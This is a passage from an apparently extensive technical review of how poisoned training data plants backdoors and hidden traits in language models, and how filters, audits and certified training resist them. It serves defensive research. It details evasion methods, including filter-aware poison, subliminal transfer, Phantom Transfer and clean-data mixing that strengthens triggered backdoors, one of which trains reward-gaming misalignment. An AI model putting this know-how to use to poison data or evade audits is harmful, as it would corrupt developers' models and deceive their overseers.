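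The method assumes that poisoned examples form their own cluster and are a minority. It also relies on labels, which ordinary text does not have. A later method, CUBE, determines the number of clusters from the data instead of fixing it in advance.

Spectral signatures, which Tran, Li and Madry introduced in 2018, look for a direction instead of a cluster. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, presents them as a standard way to find outliers among learned features. Let hᵢ be the representation of example i and μ the average over all examples. The developer

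1. centres the representations by computing hᵢ − μ,
2. finds the top singular vector v, which is the direction in which the centred representations vary most,
3. scores each example by its squared projection, sᵢ = ((hᵢ − μ) · v)², and
4. removes the examples with the highest scores and trains again.

A short calculation shows when this can work. Suppose that a share ε of the examples is poisoned and that the average poisoned example lies at distance D from the average clean one. The poison then adds ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance along the line joining the two averages. If clean examples vary little along that line, v will point along it only if the added variance exceeds σ², the variance of the clean data in their own most variable direction. This requires

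D > σ ÷ √(ε(1 − ε)).

At a poison rate of 10%, D must exceed 3.3σ, which is plausible for a strong backdoor. With 250 poisoned documents in a billion, D must exceed 2,000σ. In a web corpus, v would almost certainly reflect something mundane, like the difference between English prose and computer code.

SPECTRE, a refinement by Hayase and colleagues from 2021, deals with this natural variation. It first estimates the mean μ̂ and the covariance Σ̂ of the clean data with robust statistics, which limit how much a minority of extreme points can affect the result. It then rescales each representation to

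zᵢ = Σ̂^(−1/2) (hᵢ − μ̂).

SPECTRE rescales the data by an estimate of the clean examples' covariance, so that clean examples vary equally in all directions and a modest shift due to poison can stand out. An ordinary covariance estimate would include the spread that the poison causes, and rescaling by it would shrink that shift. SPECTRE therefore assumes that the clean majority is regular enough for its covariance to be estimated despite the poison.

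Even perfect rescaling would not make the method work at web scale. If 250 poisoned documents in a billion lay ten standard deviations from the mean in the same direction, they would raise the variance in that direction by 0.0025% (0.00000025 × 10²). This is smaller than the chance error in a variance estimated from a billion examples, which is about 0.0045% for normally distributed data.

GradSentry, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, avoids comparing examples with each other. For each example, it computes the gradient, which describes how training on that example would change the weights. It uses only part of the gradient of the model's final layer, which turns internal activations into probabilities for the next token. This gradient is a matrix, and its singular values g₁ to g₁₆ measure how strongly the change acts in its 16 main directions. With pⱼ = gⱼ ÷ (g₁ + … + g₁₆), the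 score is

H = −(1 ÷ ln 16) × Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ.

H is near 0 if the change is concentrated in one direction and near 1 if it is spread evenly. Zhao and colleagues argue that a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, but that from a poisoned one the model has to learn both the normal answer and the link between the trigger and the malicious ending, which spreads the change over more directions. GradSentry assumes that the distribution of scores has two peaks and sets its threshold at the dip between them.

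### What these filters catch in fine-tuning data

Zhao and colleagues compared GradSentry with CUBE and with GraCeFul, which clusters gradients. The table gives the range of recall over the 16 combinations of dataset and trigger. The last two columns come from a separate test on datasets without poison, so everything a filter removed was a false positive.

| Filter | Recall at a 10% poison rate | Clean examples removed, average | Clean examples removed, range over datasets |
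|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | 98.2–100% | 26.6% | 8.8–43.2% |
| GraCeFul | 88.5–100% | 20.6% | 4.3–47.5% |
| GradSentry | 100% | 2.8% | 0.1–10.6% |

All three filters cut the ASR to 0.3% or less, which is a good result for developers who fine-tune on data from strangers. On the smallest dataset, GraCeFul missed between 35 and 39 of about 340 poisoned examples, and the ASR was still zero. A filter can therefore stop an attack without catching every poisoned example, if too few remain to teach the backdoor. The clustering methods, however, removed many examples even when the data contained no poison.

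GradSentry's performance depended heavily on the choice of representation. It worked well on the final layer and on several matrices just before it, but on some matrices in the middle of the network, its automatic threshold flagged the entire dataset. Poison that is easy to separate in one representation can be undetectable in another, and a developer who does not know the attack cannot be sure which one to use.

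The attacks in this comparison were also fairly conspicuous. All the poisoned answers contained the same invitation to click a link, so a search for repeated phrases might have found them too. Zhao and colleagues tested an attacker who knew how GradSentry works and tried to disguise the gradients by adding ordinary sentences and including more of the correct answer. GradSentry still caught every poisoned example, but this attacker had to keep the original trigger and malicious ending, which were the most suspicious parts.

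The lowest poison rate Zhao and colleagues tested was 1%, which is 40,000 times the rate of 250 documents in a billion. They say that using their method in pretraining needs further study.

### Asking a language model to judge each example

An LLM judge reads a training example and decides whether it looks malicious or low-quality. This method assumes that a careful reader could recognise the poison from a single example. That is reasonable for an answer that explains how to commit a crime, but less reasonable for poison that teaches a harmless-looking behaviour in the wrong circumstances.

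*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of more than 200 backdoor experiments, tested whether GPT-4 could detect triggers in inputs. GPT-4 struggled when the backdoor made a model refuse ordinary requests. In those attacks, a poisoned example was a normal instruction with a phrase like "Current year: 2024" added, followed by a polite refusal, and neither part looks suspicious on its own. Detecting triggers in inputs is a little different from cleaning a training set, but a model that screens training data faces the same difficulty.

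*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested an LLM judge and three detectors of anomalous text on poisoned training data. One detector, CVDD, learns a set of vectors that describe normal text and looks for examples that match them poorly. DATE learns what normal text looks like by solving artificial tasks about its words and sequences, and SIK converts text embeddings into sparse features that should isolate unusual examples. The researchers ran each detector on the instructions alone, the responses alone and the two together. Most configurations found no poisoned examples. The poison consisted of ordinary, relevant questions and answers, so better scoring of individual examples may not solve the problem.

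### Ordinary cleaning of pretraining data

Developers already clean web text for reasons unrelated to security. Simple rules remove pages that are very short, repeat the same lines or contain too many symbols. A small classifier then often selects pages that resemble a reference collection of good writing. These filters remove poisoned pages only if those pages look like junk.

Quality filtering can help an attacker whose pages are well written. If a filter discards 90% of the crawled web but keeps all the poisoned pages, the poisoned share of the data rises tenfold. The number of poisoned pages, which mattered more in the backdoor experiments, stays the same.

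Deduplication removes repeated text. To find exact copies, a program computes a short fingerprint of each page and looks for matches. To find near-copies, it splits pages into overlapping sequences of words and estimates

similarity = number of sequences that both pages contain ÷ number of sequences that at least one contains.

Hashing techniques make deduplication feasible without comparing every pair of pages. Deduplication would reduce 250 copies of a poisoned page to one. But it assumes that the attacker repeats the same text, which is no longer a safe assumption because a language model can write 250 different pages on the same subject for very little money.

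### The arithmetic of rare poison

Suppose a developer filters a billion documents, of which 250 are poisoned, with a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%:

- poisoned documents that remain: 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 on average
- clean documents lost: 999,999,750 × 0.01 ≈ 10 million
- share of removed documents that are poisoned: 247.5 ÷ 10,000,245 ≈ 0.0025%, or one in about 40,000

Losing 1% of the corpus may be acceptable, unless the filter mostly removes text in rare languages or on unusual subjects. More seriously, the filter does not reveal whether an attack took place, because it also removes about ten million documents from a clean corpus. Checking all of them by hand, at ten seconds each, would take about 14 working years. A large company could afford that, but the reviewers would still have to recognise the poison.

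The remaining 2.5 documents are far below the 250 that planted the gibberish backdoor, so this attack would probably fail. An attacker who expects the filter can plant more. If k poisoned documents have to survive a filter with recall r, the attacker must plant about

k ÷ (1 − r).

For k = 250 surviving documents, an attacker must plant on average 2,500 at 90% recall, 25,000 at 99% and 250,000 at 99.9%. To be 97% sure of 250 survivors at 99% recall, the attacker would plant about 28,000, roughly a hundred times as many as without the filter. This doesn't guarantee anything, but it may deter someone who has to edit encyclopedia pages by hand, and it gives the developer more chances to notice the attack.

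The calculation also overestimates the filter's protection, because it assumes that recall is fixed. A benchmark measures recall only on the attacks it contains, and recall could be far lower on documents written to evade that particular filter. If the filter's code is public, an attacker can run it privately and publish only the documents that pass. At 99% recall, the attacker still has to draft 25,000 documents to get 250 that pass, but only has to plant those 250, and drafting is easier than planting. Keeping a filter's details secret therefore has some value.

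Stacking filters helps insofar as they make different mistakes. Two independent filters, each with 99% recall, would together catch 99.99% of poisoned documents, and the attacker would need 2.5 million documents. But fluent text on an ordinary subject is likely to pass both a perplexity check and a quality classifier, and the false positives of the two filters add up even if both miss the same poisoned documents.

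### What scoring a whole corpus costs

Training a model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, of which about two are for the forward pass, which computes the representations. If the scoring model is as large as the model to be trained, running it over the corpus once therefore adds about a third to the computation needed for training. Computing gradients as well takes as much computation as the training run itself. Activation clustering and spectral signatures, as originally proposed, take even more because they involve training, scoring and training again. The total is (6 + 2 + 6) ÷ 6, or about 2.3, times the computation of a normal training run.

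Reading the documents with an LLM judge that has a hundredth of the trained model's parameters would add only about 0.3% to the training compute. GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example with a 7-billion-parameter model. For a billion examples, that comes to between 230 and 580 days on a single processor, or less than a day on a thousand. Web pages are longer than the short questions in the experiment, so processing them would take several times longer, but the compute would still be small next to that needed to train a frontier model. Methods that compare every example with every other scale much worse, because a billion documents form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs.

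Compute is therefore a serious obstacle for some filters but not all. The harder problem is that a small model's representation may not separate poisoned data from clean data, because the attack may depend on something that only the large model learns.

### Attackers who design poison around the filter

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence. They worked with linear classifiers, mostly support vector machines, which separate two classes of data with a flat boundary. The attacker could add poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data and wanted to increase the model's errors on ordinary test data. The defender removed the 5% of examples in each class that had the highest scores on one of five measures:

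- the distance from the centre of the example's class
- that distance measured only along the line between the two class centres
- how badly a model trained on all the data fits the example
- how much of the example lies outside the main directions of variation in the data
- the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour

Older attacks, designed without defences in mind, failed against these filters, but the new attacks succeeded against all five. The error rate of a spam detector rose from 3% to 24% on an email dataset, and the error rate of a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative rose from 12% to 29%.

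One weakness the attacks exploited is that some filters measure how far an example is from its nearest neighbours. A poisoned example with several others close by therefore looks normal, even if the whole group is far from the clean data. Koh and colleagues proved that bunching the poison together need not weaken the attack. For support vector machines and logistic regression, any model that an attacker can produce with poison from a fixed, convex permitted region can also be produced with copies of just two distinct points, one for each class. An attacker can get around deduplication by making slight random changes to the copies.

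Other filters depend on averages, which 3% of the data can hardly change. This makes the filters predictable, so an attacker can work out in advance which examples they will accept and choose the most damaging ones.

The result has limits. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. When the defender used a different optimiser or loss function from the one the attacker had planned for, the filter based on poor fit greatly reduced the damage. The poisoned emails and reviews were lists of word counts that might not have matched any grammatical text, so a human reader could have noticed something wrong. None of the models was a language model, and the attacks degraded general performance instead of planting a backdoor.

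The experiment shows that a filter's success against attacks designed without it in mind is weak evidence that it will stop attacks designed to beat it. It does not show that every filter for LLM training data must fail. The difference in goals may also favour today's attackers, since Koh and colleagues note that targeted attacks need less control over the training data than attacks on overall accuracy.

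### Filtering for a known topic

Filtering a pretraining corpus can work well when the developer knows what to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran one of the few experiments to filter a large pretraining corpus and then train models from scratch on the result. They wanted to prevent models from learning facts related to biological weapons. This was not a defence against poisoning, since the documents they removed were mostly ordinary scientific text.

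Their pipeline had two stages. In the first, a language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and a program searched the corpus for them. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. In the second, the rest could go to a small classifier, which the researchers had trained on 198,184 labelled documents to distinguish dangerous biology from harmless biology and general text. Because string matching, which needs little computation, cleared most of the corpus, the classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. The whole run took about a day and a half on 80 processors.

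O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search had flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In the smaller, higher-quality dataset that they used at the end of training, the word search alone removed 9.4% of the documents. Adding the classifier reduced this to 5.0%, because it classified nearly half of the flagged documents as false alarms.

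The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the filtered subject when they had to rate each possible answer separately, and their general abilities did not measurably decline. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about the subject, more than ten times as much as the best methods that suppress knowledge after training could withstand. But they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

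Poison is much harder to filter out when its content is unknown. O'Brien and colleagues knew which subject they wanted to remove, so they could collect thousands of examples and train a classifier on them. A developer looking for unknown poison has no such examples and doesn't know whether the attack concerns a politician, a software library or a meaningless string. Scientific papers on viruses are also easier to detect because they use the vocabulary of virology, and their writers, unlike an attacker, had no reason to hide it from a filter.

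Filtering mistakes also have different consequences when the target is poisoned data. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, which was practical because the subject was narrow. If their filter missed a few relevant papers, the model would probably still lack most of the knowledge. But an attacker may need only a few hundred poisoned documents to survive filtering.

It is also unclear whether filtering works beyond factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which filtering toxic and other harmful text from pretraining data sometimes left safety-trained models easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that models learn precise facts from a small set of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts, whereas general tendencies, such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests, can arise without any particular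 document. This hypothesis matters here because many backdoors trigger a tendency rather than teach a fact.

Topic filtering is most useful against poison that the developer can anticipate or has already found. A company could apply stricter checks to every document that mentions its own products. If a developer found a few poisoned pages about a software library, it could use them to build a word list and a classifier, then search the rest of the corpus for pages on the same subject before training the next model.

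## Poison that no single training example reveals

Some poison works through a slight statistical tendency across thousands of examples, each of which an honest writer could have produced. A topic filter can't catch it because the examples share no topic, and most other filters only catch examples that look unusual in some way.

Suppose that a dataset consists of lists of numbers, and that 417 appears in 1% of clean lists but in 1.5% of poisoned ones. A list that contains 417 is only 1.5 times as likely to come from the poisoned source as from the clean one, and a list without it is about equally likely to come from either, so an inspector who judges one list at a time could not notice the difference. Among 10,000 lists, we would expect 417 in about 100 if they are clean and in 150 if they are poisoned. Chance variation is only about 10, so an inspector who counts numbers across the whole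 dataset and has a clean one for comparison could notice the difference. That inspector still would not know which lists to delete, because 98.5% of the poisoned lists do not contain 417.

*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) showed that defences which check training examples or outputs one at a time have a fundamental weakness, because ordinary variation in harmless text can carry hidden information. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, meaning it behaves harmfully in ways its developer did not intend.

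### Subliminal learning

The best-known case is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student then named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned teachers passed on their misalignment in the same way. The effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when, for example, GPT-4.1 wrote the lists and a Qwen model learned from them.

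Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason for this condition. If teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step on any text the teacher generates moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. The student therefore picks up some of the teacher's other traits, whatever the text is about.

The condition now looks like a matter of degree. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the experiment with small models of 160 million parameters in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students preferred the target animal more strongly than any student in the control group, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had read their pretraining data in a different order, this happened in 19% of runs, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

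Tang and colleagues also replaced every number in the lists with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number overall. In the Pythia models, 40–92% of the effect remained, so the frequencies of individual numbers, such as 417, carried much of the signal. In the OLMo models, only 5–36% remained, so the rest must have depended on how the numbers were combined.

The content of the text matters little. Gisler and colleagues had a teacher model with a preference for dolphins paraphrase sentences that insulted dolphins, and used an LLM judge to discard unfaithful paraphrases. Training on the remaining paraphrases still raised a student model's preference for dolphins by 18.1 points, compared with 19.1 when the sentences had nothing to do with animals. But the effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested.

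Subliminal learning can also transmit a backdoor. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student model trained only on the teacher's number lists, which contained neither names nor French, gave French answers to 23.5% of prompts with female names and to none with male names.

Researchers still disagree about how robust the phenomenon is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it often vanished when the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, differed between training and testing. In one case, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt from its training and in 12.9% with an empty one, compared with 8.9% before fine-tuning. They attributed the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning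 that saves computing resources by training a small addition to the weights instead of the weights themselves. That conclusion was too strong, because Tang and colleagues obtained the effect while training all the weights. The dependence on context is still an obstacle for an attacker.

### Eleven defences against one attack

Lists of numbers that work mainly on one base model pose little threat to a developer who trains on ordinary text. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) developed an attack without these restrictions and used it to test defences. Their poisoned fine-tuning data consisted of short, ordinary answers to everyday requests, such as "A software intermediary" in response to a question about what an API is. Yet models trained on this data came to favour Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom, depending on the dataset.

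The researchers measured the attack success rate (ASR) by asking the model 50 questions such as "Name your favourite country", apparently once each, and counting how often it named the target. The table averages results over four student models and four targets, and Google's Gemma-3 wrote the data in every case.

| Defence | What the defender knew about the attack | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51% |
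| Delete 10% of examples at random | nothing | 55.7% |
| Word-frequency filter | nothing | 51.6% |
| Word-frequency filter | had a clean version of the same dataset | 52.8% |
| LLM judge | nothing | 53.3% |
| LLM judge | the method and the target | 47.7% |
| Another model paraphrases every answer | nothing | 35.9% |

The average after training on clean data was 0.25%. Random deletion, the control, cannot plausibly have strengthened the attack, so differences of about five points are probably noise. Only paraphrasing clearly helped, but most of the effect remained.

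The filters failed because they missed almost all of the poisoned examples. The two word-frequency filters flagged between 4.1% and 5.4% of them, and the informed judge flagged between 1.4% and 5.8%. The uninformed judge flagged at most 1.2%, although it flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset.

These filters can work against other attacks. The uninformed versions caught every example of a conventional backdoor that relied on an odd trigger word. Both informed filters caught every example in a dataset of innocuous-looking facts that leads models to adopt Hitler's persona. In another dataset, which used the names of Israeli dishes, the informed judge caught every poisoned example and the word counts caught none. Draganov and colleagues also rebuilt two of the covert attacks that Davies and colleagues had devised. An informed judge removed all 1,035 poisoned examples from each and kept all 1,035 clean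 ones. A judge that is given a hidden code can therefore easily find the examples that use it. No one can give a judge such a code for Phantom Transfer, because even its inventors don't know which features of the text carry the effect.

The other five defences were tested on GPT-4.1 Mini. Three of them, activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE, are filters that detect outliers in a model's representations. With these three, the attack success rate stayed between 30% and 82%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the filters are designed to find a poisoned minority and these datasets were entirely poisoned.

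The strongest of the five was a classifier trained on real examples of the attacks it had to stop. It sorted examples into clean ones and the four kinds of poison with 40% accuracy, where guessing would give 20%, so each example does contain some evidence, but not much. Filtering with this classifier reduced the ASR for Stalin from 65% to zero, but left it at 34% for Catholicism, 36% for the United Kingdom and 56% for Reagan. The claim that Phantom Transfer survives all eleven defences therefore needs qualifying, because one of the eleven was random deletion and another stopped one of the four attacks.

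The attack survives paraphrasing, which is a clue to how it works. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that paraphrasing or shuffling destroys the signal in ordinary subliminal data. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models from different companies learn similar associations from similar pretraining text, such as a link between a country and a certain way of framing things. A paraphrase would preserve some of that framing, and any model that had learned the association could respond to it. The team has not identified the features responsible.

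### What audits of the trained models found

If filters miss the poison, a developer can examine the finished model. Draganov and colleagues tried three kinds of audit on models poisoned to favour Reagan. In one, they asked the model directly about its favourite thing or its loyalties, and GPT-5 judged the answers. GPT-5 concluded that something was wrong in every evaluation of a poisoned model, and in 30% of evaluations of a clean Gemma-3.

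GPT-5 was much worse at identifying what was wrong. Depending on the model, it recognised that someone had steered the model's opinions in 0% to 60% of evaluations, and it mentioned Reagan in at most 40%. The comparison with a clean model is also inexact, because three of the four poisoned models were not versions of Gemma-3.

In another audit, the researchers wrote the start of an answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and let the model continue. The results were mixed, and the researchers couldn't use this method on the closed GPT models. The third audit used Petri, a tool in which one language model questions another and a judge grades the conversation. Under Petri's standard instructions, the poisoned models scored 6.2 to 7.8 out of 10 for needing attention, and the clean model scored 6.4.

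In a backdoored version, the model favoured Catholicism mainly when the prompt referred to Reagan. Neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing stopped it. Direct questions raised suspicion in 0–20% of evaluations for three of the four backdoored models and 80% for the fourth, compared with 10% for the clean model. The questions never exposed the backdoor or led the judge to mention Reagan or Catholicism.

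### How far the attack reaches

The main experiments used fine-tuning sets in which every example was poisoned. When Draganov and colleagues added clean data, the effect depended on the poison rate, not the poison count: 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for simple backdoors. Because the rate matters here, a supplier who sells a developer a complete fine-tuning dataset could carry out the attack, but someone who plants a few hundred web pages could not reach a rate anywhere near 40%.

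Clean data is therefore a partial defence, provided that the developer has enough of it from a source that the attacker does not control.

The attacker's goal was also narrow. The poisoning changed which country, religion or leader the models named as a favourite, and the experiments did not test whether the same method could make a model write insecure code. Even for opinions, success was hard to predict. Across 30 public figures, the largest Gemma-3 model named Neil Armstrong 54 percentage points more often after poisoning, but named Picasso and George Orwell no more often than before. The researchers did not formally test human reviewers, who might notice a pattern that the automated judges missed.

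### Clean data that brings out a backdoor

Clean data weakened the poison or made little difference in the experiments described so far, but it can also make poison more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that some poisoned examples had little effect alone but created a backdoor once the researchers added clean examples of the same kind. The title refers to homeopathy, a pseudoscience whose remedies supposedly grow stronger with dilution.

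In the main experiment, a teacher model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. No list contained any German. The student model, Qwen3-8B, never answered in German when trained on these lists alone. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for users with other names or no name. With these added, the student answered 72.0% of ordinary questions in German if the prompt mentioned Michael, and none if it didn't. With a Gemma model, the rate went from 0% to 98.7%.

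More training does not explain the result. Qwen3-8B still produced no German when it trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture took. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, without clean data, led to German in at most 4.0% of answers. With the dataset fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate was zero when all were clean or all were poisoned, and peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned.

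The effect does not require a teacher model. In another experiment, the poisoned examples were 600 requests from a user called Michael to name a bird, each answered with an outdated name from an 1838 book. Qwen3-8B trained on these alone wrote like someone from the 19th century in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. It did so in 71.9% when the training data also included 20,000 requests from other users, answered with names still in use. The LLM judge that rated the answers was lenient, so the increase is more informative than the exact percentages.

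The third experiment tested for misalignment, using poisoned examples in which a model gamed the grading criteria of small tasks under a system prompt that asked it to. Developers sometimes use such prompts deliberately, hoping that the model will connect the bad behaviour with the request and not show it otherwise. After training on 970 of these examples, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that prompt, up from 4.3% before training. When the researchers replaced 80% of the examples with clean ones, leaving fewer than 200 poisoned examples, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary system prompt it was 4.5%. These figures are somewhat pessimistic because they come from the point in each run when misalignment was highest.

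Clean data works only if it resembles the poisoned examples in everything except the trigger and the trait. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean lists with general instruction data brought the rate back to 0%. Removing the names from all the lists also eliminated the German answers. In the misalignment experiment, general instructions raised the rate to 9.7%, while mathematics problems had no such effect.

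### Why contrast matters: a regression model

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. The student has to decide what causes the trait, such as German, and has two candidates. One is the task of continuing a list, and the other is the trigger, the name Michael. Let b₁ be the amount of the trait that it attributes to the task and b₂ the amount that it attributes to the trigger. A poisoned example contains both features, so the student should predict b₁ + b₂ = 1. A clean example contains only the task, so it should predict b₁ = 0. With nₚ poisoned and n꜀ clean examples, the student minimises

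nₚ(1 − b₁ − b₂)² + n꜀b₁² + ab₁² + cb₂².

The last two terms penalise moving away from the original model. The researchers assume that a is much smaller than c. The task shapes the whole request and answer, so a small change in the weights can attach a trait to the task. A single name is a weak feature, so attaching a trait to it takes a larger change.

Take a = 1 and c = 10. The solutions are:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Attributed to the task (b₁) | Attributed to the trigger (b₂) |
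|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

When the student is trained on only ten poisoned examples, it learns to link the trait almost entirely to the task, because that link is easier to learn. The task is continuing a list, which ordinary conversations don't involve, so the trait doesn't appear in them. Adding ninety clean examples, which contain the task without the trait, makes the student link the trait to the name instead, and the name can occur in any conversation. Using ten times as much poison without adding clean data hardly changes b₂.

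The general solution also includes a number q between 0 and 1 for how closely the clean examples match the poisoned task:

b₂ = 1 ÷ (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + qn꜀)).

Adding any amount of unrelated clean data leaves b₂ at 0.08, because q = 0. As the developer adds more perfectly matching data, b₂ approaches 1 ÷ (1 + c/nₚ), which is 0.5 in this example. This limit depends on the number of poisoned examples, so a minimum number is necessary. In the German experiment with 100,000 clean lists, the minimum for Qwen3-8B was about 500.

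Measurements inside the model fit this account. A student trained only on poisoned lists shifted slightly towards German internally, for prompts with and without Michael, but too little to affect its answers. In a student trained on the mixture, the shift was about six times as large for prompts with Michael. For other prompts, the remaining internal change was mostly unrelated to German.

The regression does not fit every result. It predicts that poison alone never works, yet 50,000 poisoned lists without clean data were enough for the attack to work on the Gemma model. It also predicts that more matching clean data never weakens the attack, but with only 500 poisoned lists, the German rate fell again once the average training batch contained fewer than one poisoned list.

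That exception matters for pretraining, where a few hundred planted documents would be absent from almost every batch. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, and all their language-model experiments used two small models, so it is too early to conclude that a larger web corpus makes rare poison more dangerous.

The regression also helps explain why clean data weakened Phantom Transfer in its basic form. Clean examples contradict the poison when there is no trigger, but when there is one, they show the model where the unwanted behaviour does not apply.

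### Datasets that are safe only on their own

A cautious developer might fine-tune a small model on each new dataset, test it, and approve the dataset if nothing goes wrong. The 5,000 German lists and the 100,000 clean ones would each pass, but a model trained on both would have a backdoor. Testing every combination in advance is not feasible, because 20 datasets have more than a million possible combinations. The developer has to test the mixture it actually uses, and the test must include the trigger to reveal the backdoor.

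This could also happen without an attacker. Some developers train a model on the outputs of several specialised models. If the one that writes medical answers has an unwanted trait and the others do not, the new model might show the trait only on medical questions. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify the source, such as templates or tags, before mixing the data. They have not tested this, and the method would not remove a trigger that is part of the content, such as a name or a medical topic.

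Comparing datasets may reveal more than inspecting examples or datasets one at a time. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find an unknown trait when one teacher model has written several datasets on different tasks. The developer fine-tunes the same base model separately on each dataset and records how the weights change. A trait of the teacher should push the weights in the same direction by a similar amount every time, whereas the changes from learning each task should vary.

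Suppose that three datasets move the weights by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 along the direction of the trait, and by 1, 5 and 9 along the direction of some skill. The average movement is five times as large along the skill direction. But if the developer divides each average by the variance across the datasets, the trait scores 1 ÷ 0.0067 ≈ 150 and the skill 5 ÷ 10.7 ≈ 0.5. The full method does this for all directions at once. The developer can then push the weights further along the direction it finds and read what the model writes. In the experiments, the model began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in replies to unrelated prompts, which identified the trait without anyone guessing it.

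Egan and colleagues tested only preferences for animals. Their guarantee holds only if the trait appears consistently in every dataset and is not needed for the tasks, so it would not cover an attacker who poisons just one dataset. The method always returns some direction, so a person still has to judge whether that direction represents a harmful trait or a skill that all the datasets share.

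## Training methods that limit the influence of a few examples

Filters and audits work only if the poison looks unusual in some way. Developers who use robust training assume that some poison will get through undetected. They change the training procedure so that a small number of examples cannot change the model much.

Some of these methods provide a certificate, a proof that no choice of up to r poisoned examples could have changed a particular answer. The proof holds even against an attacker who knows the defence, a guarantee that no filter can provide. Certified methods usually produce a weaker model, and so far the strongest certificates are for small classifiers or for fine-tuning.

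### Partition and vote

Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced the simplest certified method in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, for models that sort inputs into classes. The developer

1. computes a hash of each training example, a number that depends only on that example's content,
2. uses the hash to assign the example to one of k parts,
3. trains a separate model on each part, and
4. runs all k models on every new input and returns the most common answer.

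If the developer instead assigned examples to the parts in turn, one inserted example would shift all the later ones into different parts and could change every model. Training also has to be deterministic. Levine and Feizi sort the examples within each part and fix the random seed, so that a part without poison always produces the same model.

One inserted example can therefore change only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winning answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If the lead is g votes, then after r insertions

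new lead ≥ g − 2r.

A lead of g thus tolerates g/2 insertions, rounded down. If g is even and the tie-breaking rule favours the runner-up, it tolerates one fewer. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered example may land in a different part.

This argument holds whatever the poison contains, so it applies to false facts and political slants as well as backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that backdoors are covered if the trigger would not work without poisoned training data. But each certificate covers only one input. A large lead in the vote on an ordinary prompt does not certify the answer to the same prompt with a trigger added, so the developer has to count the votes again for every prompt.

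### What it would take to tolerate 250 documents

To guarantee an answer against 250 inserted documents, the number used to plant the gibberish backdoor, the answer must lead the runner-up by at least 500 votes. If every model gives the same answer, this takes 500 models, each trained on about 1/500 of the corpus. If 80% give one answer and 20% give another, the lead is 60% of the number of models, so the developer needs 834.

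If the 260 billion tokens used for the 13-billion-parameter model in that experiment were split into 500 parts, each part would train one model on 520 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for 26 million parameters. Training all 500 models would take only 1/500 of the original computation, but no combination of such small models would come close to the original's abilities. With a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, each part could support a model of about a billion parameters, but the developer would have to run all 500 models to produce each token.

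Splitting the corpus also loses rare knowledge, because voting discounts claims found in only a few documents, whether they are true or false. A fact that appears on 50 pages reaches at most 50 of the 500 models. Those models might still win the vote if the others all give different answers from one another, but their lead could not exceed 50, so the certificate would cover at most 25 insertions.

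In practice, the ensemble would probably resist far more poison than the proof guarantees. The proof assumes that a single poisoned document can give the attacker full control of a model, but 100 documents were too few to plant the gibberish backdoor. If each small model also needed 250 poisoned documents, an attacker would have to plant about 63,000 to control a majority of 500 models, though nobody has tested this on models that small.

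### Results on image classifiers

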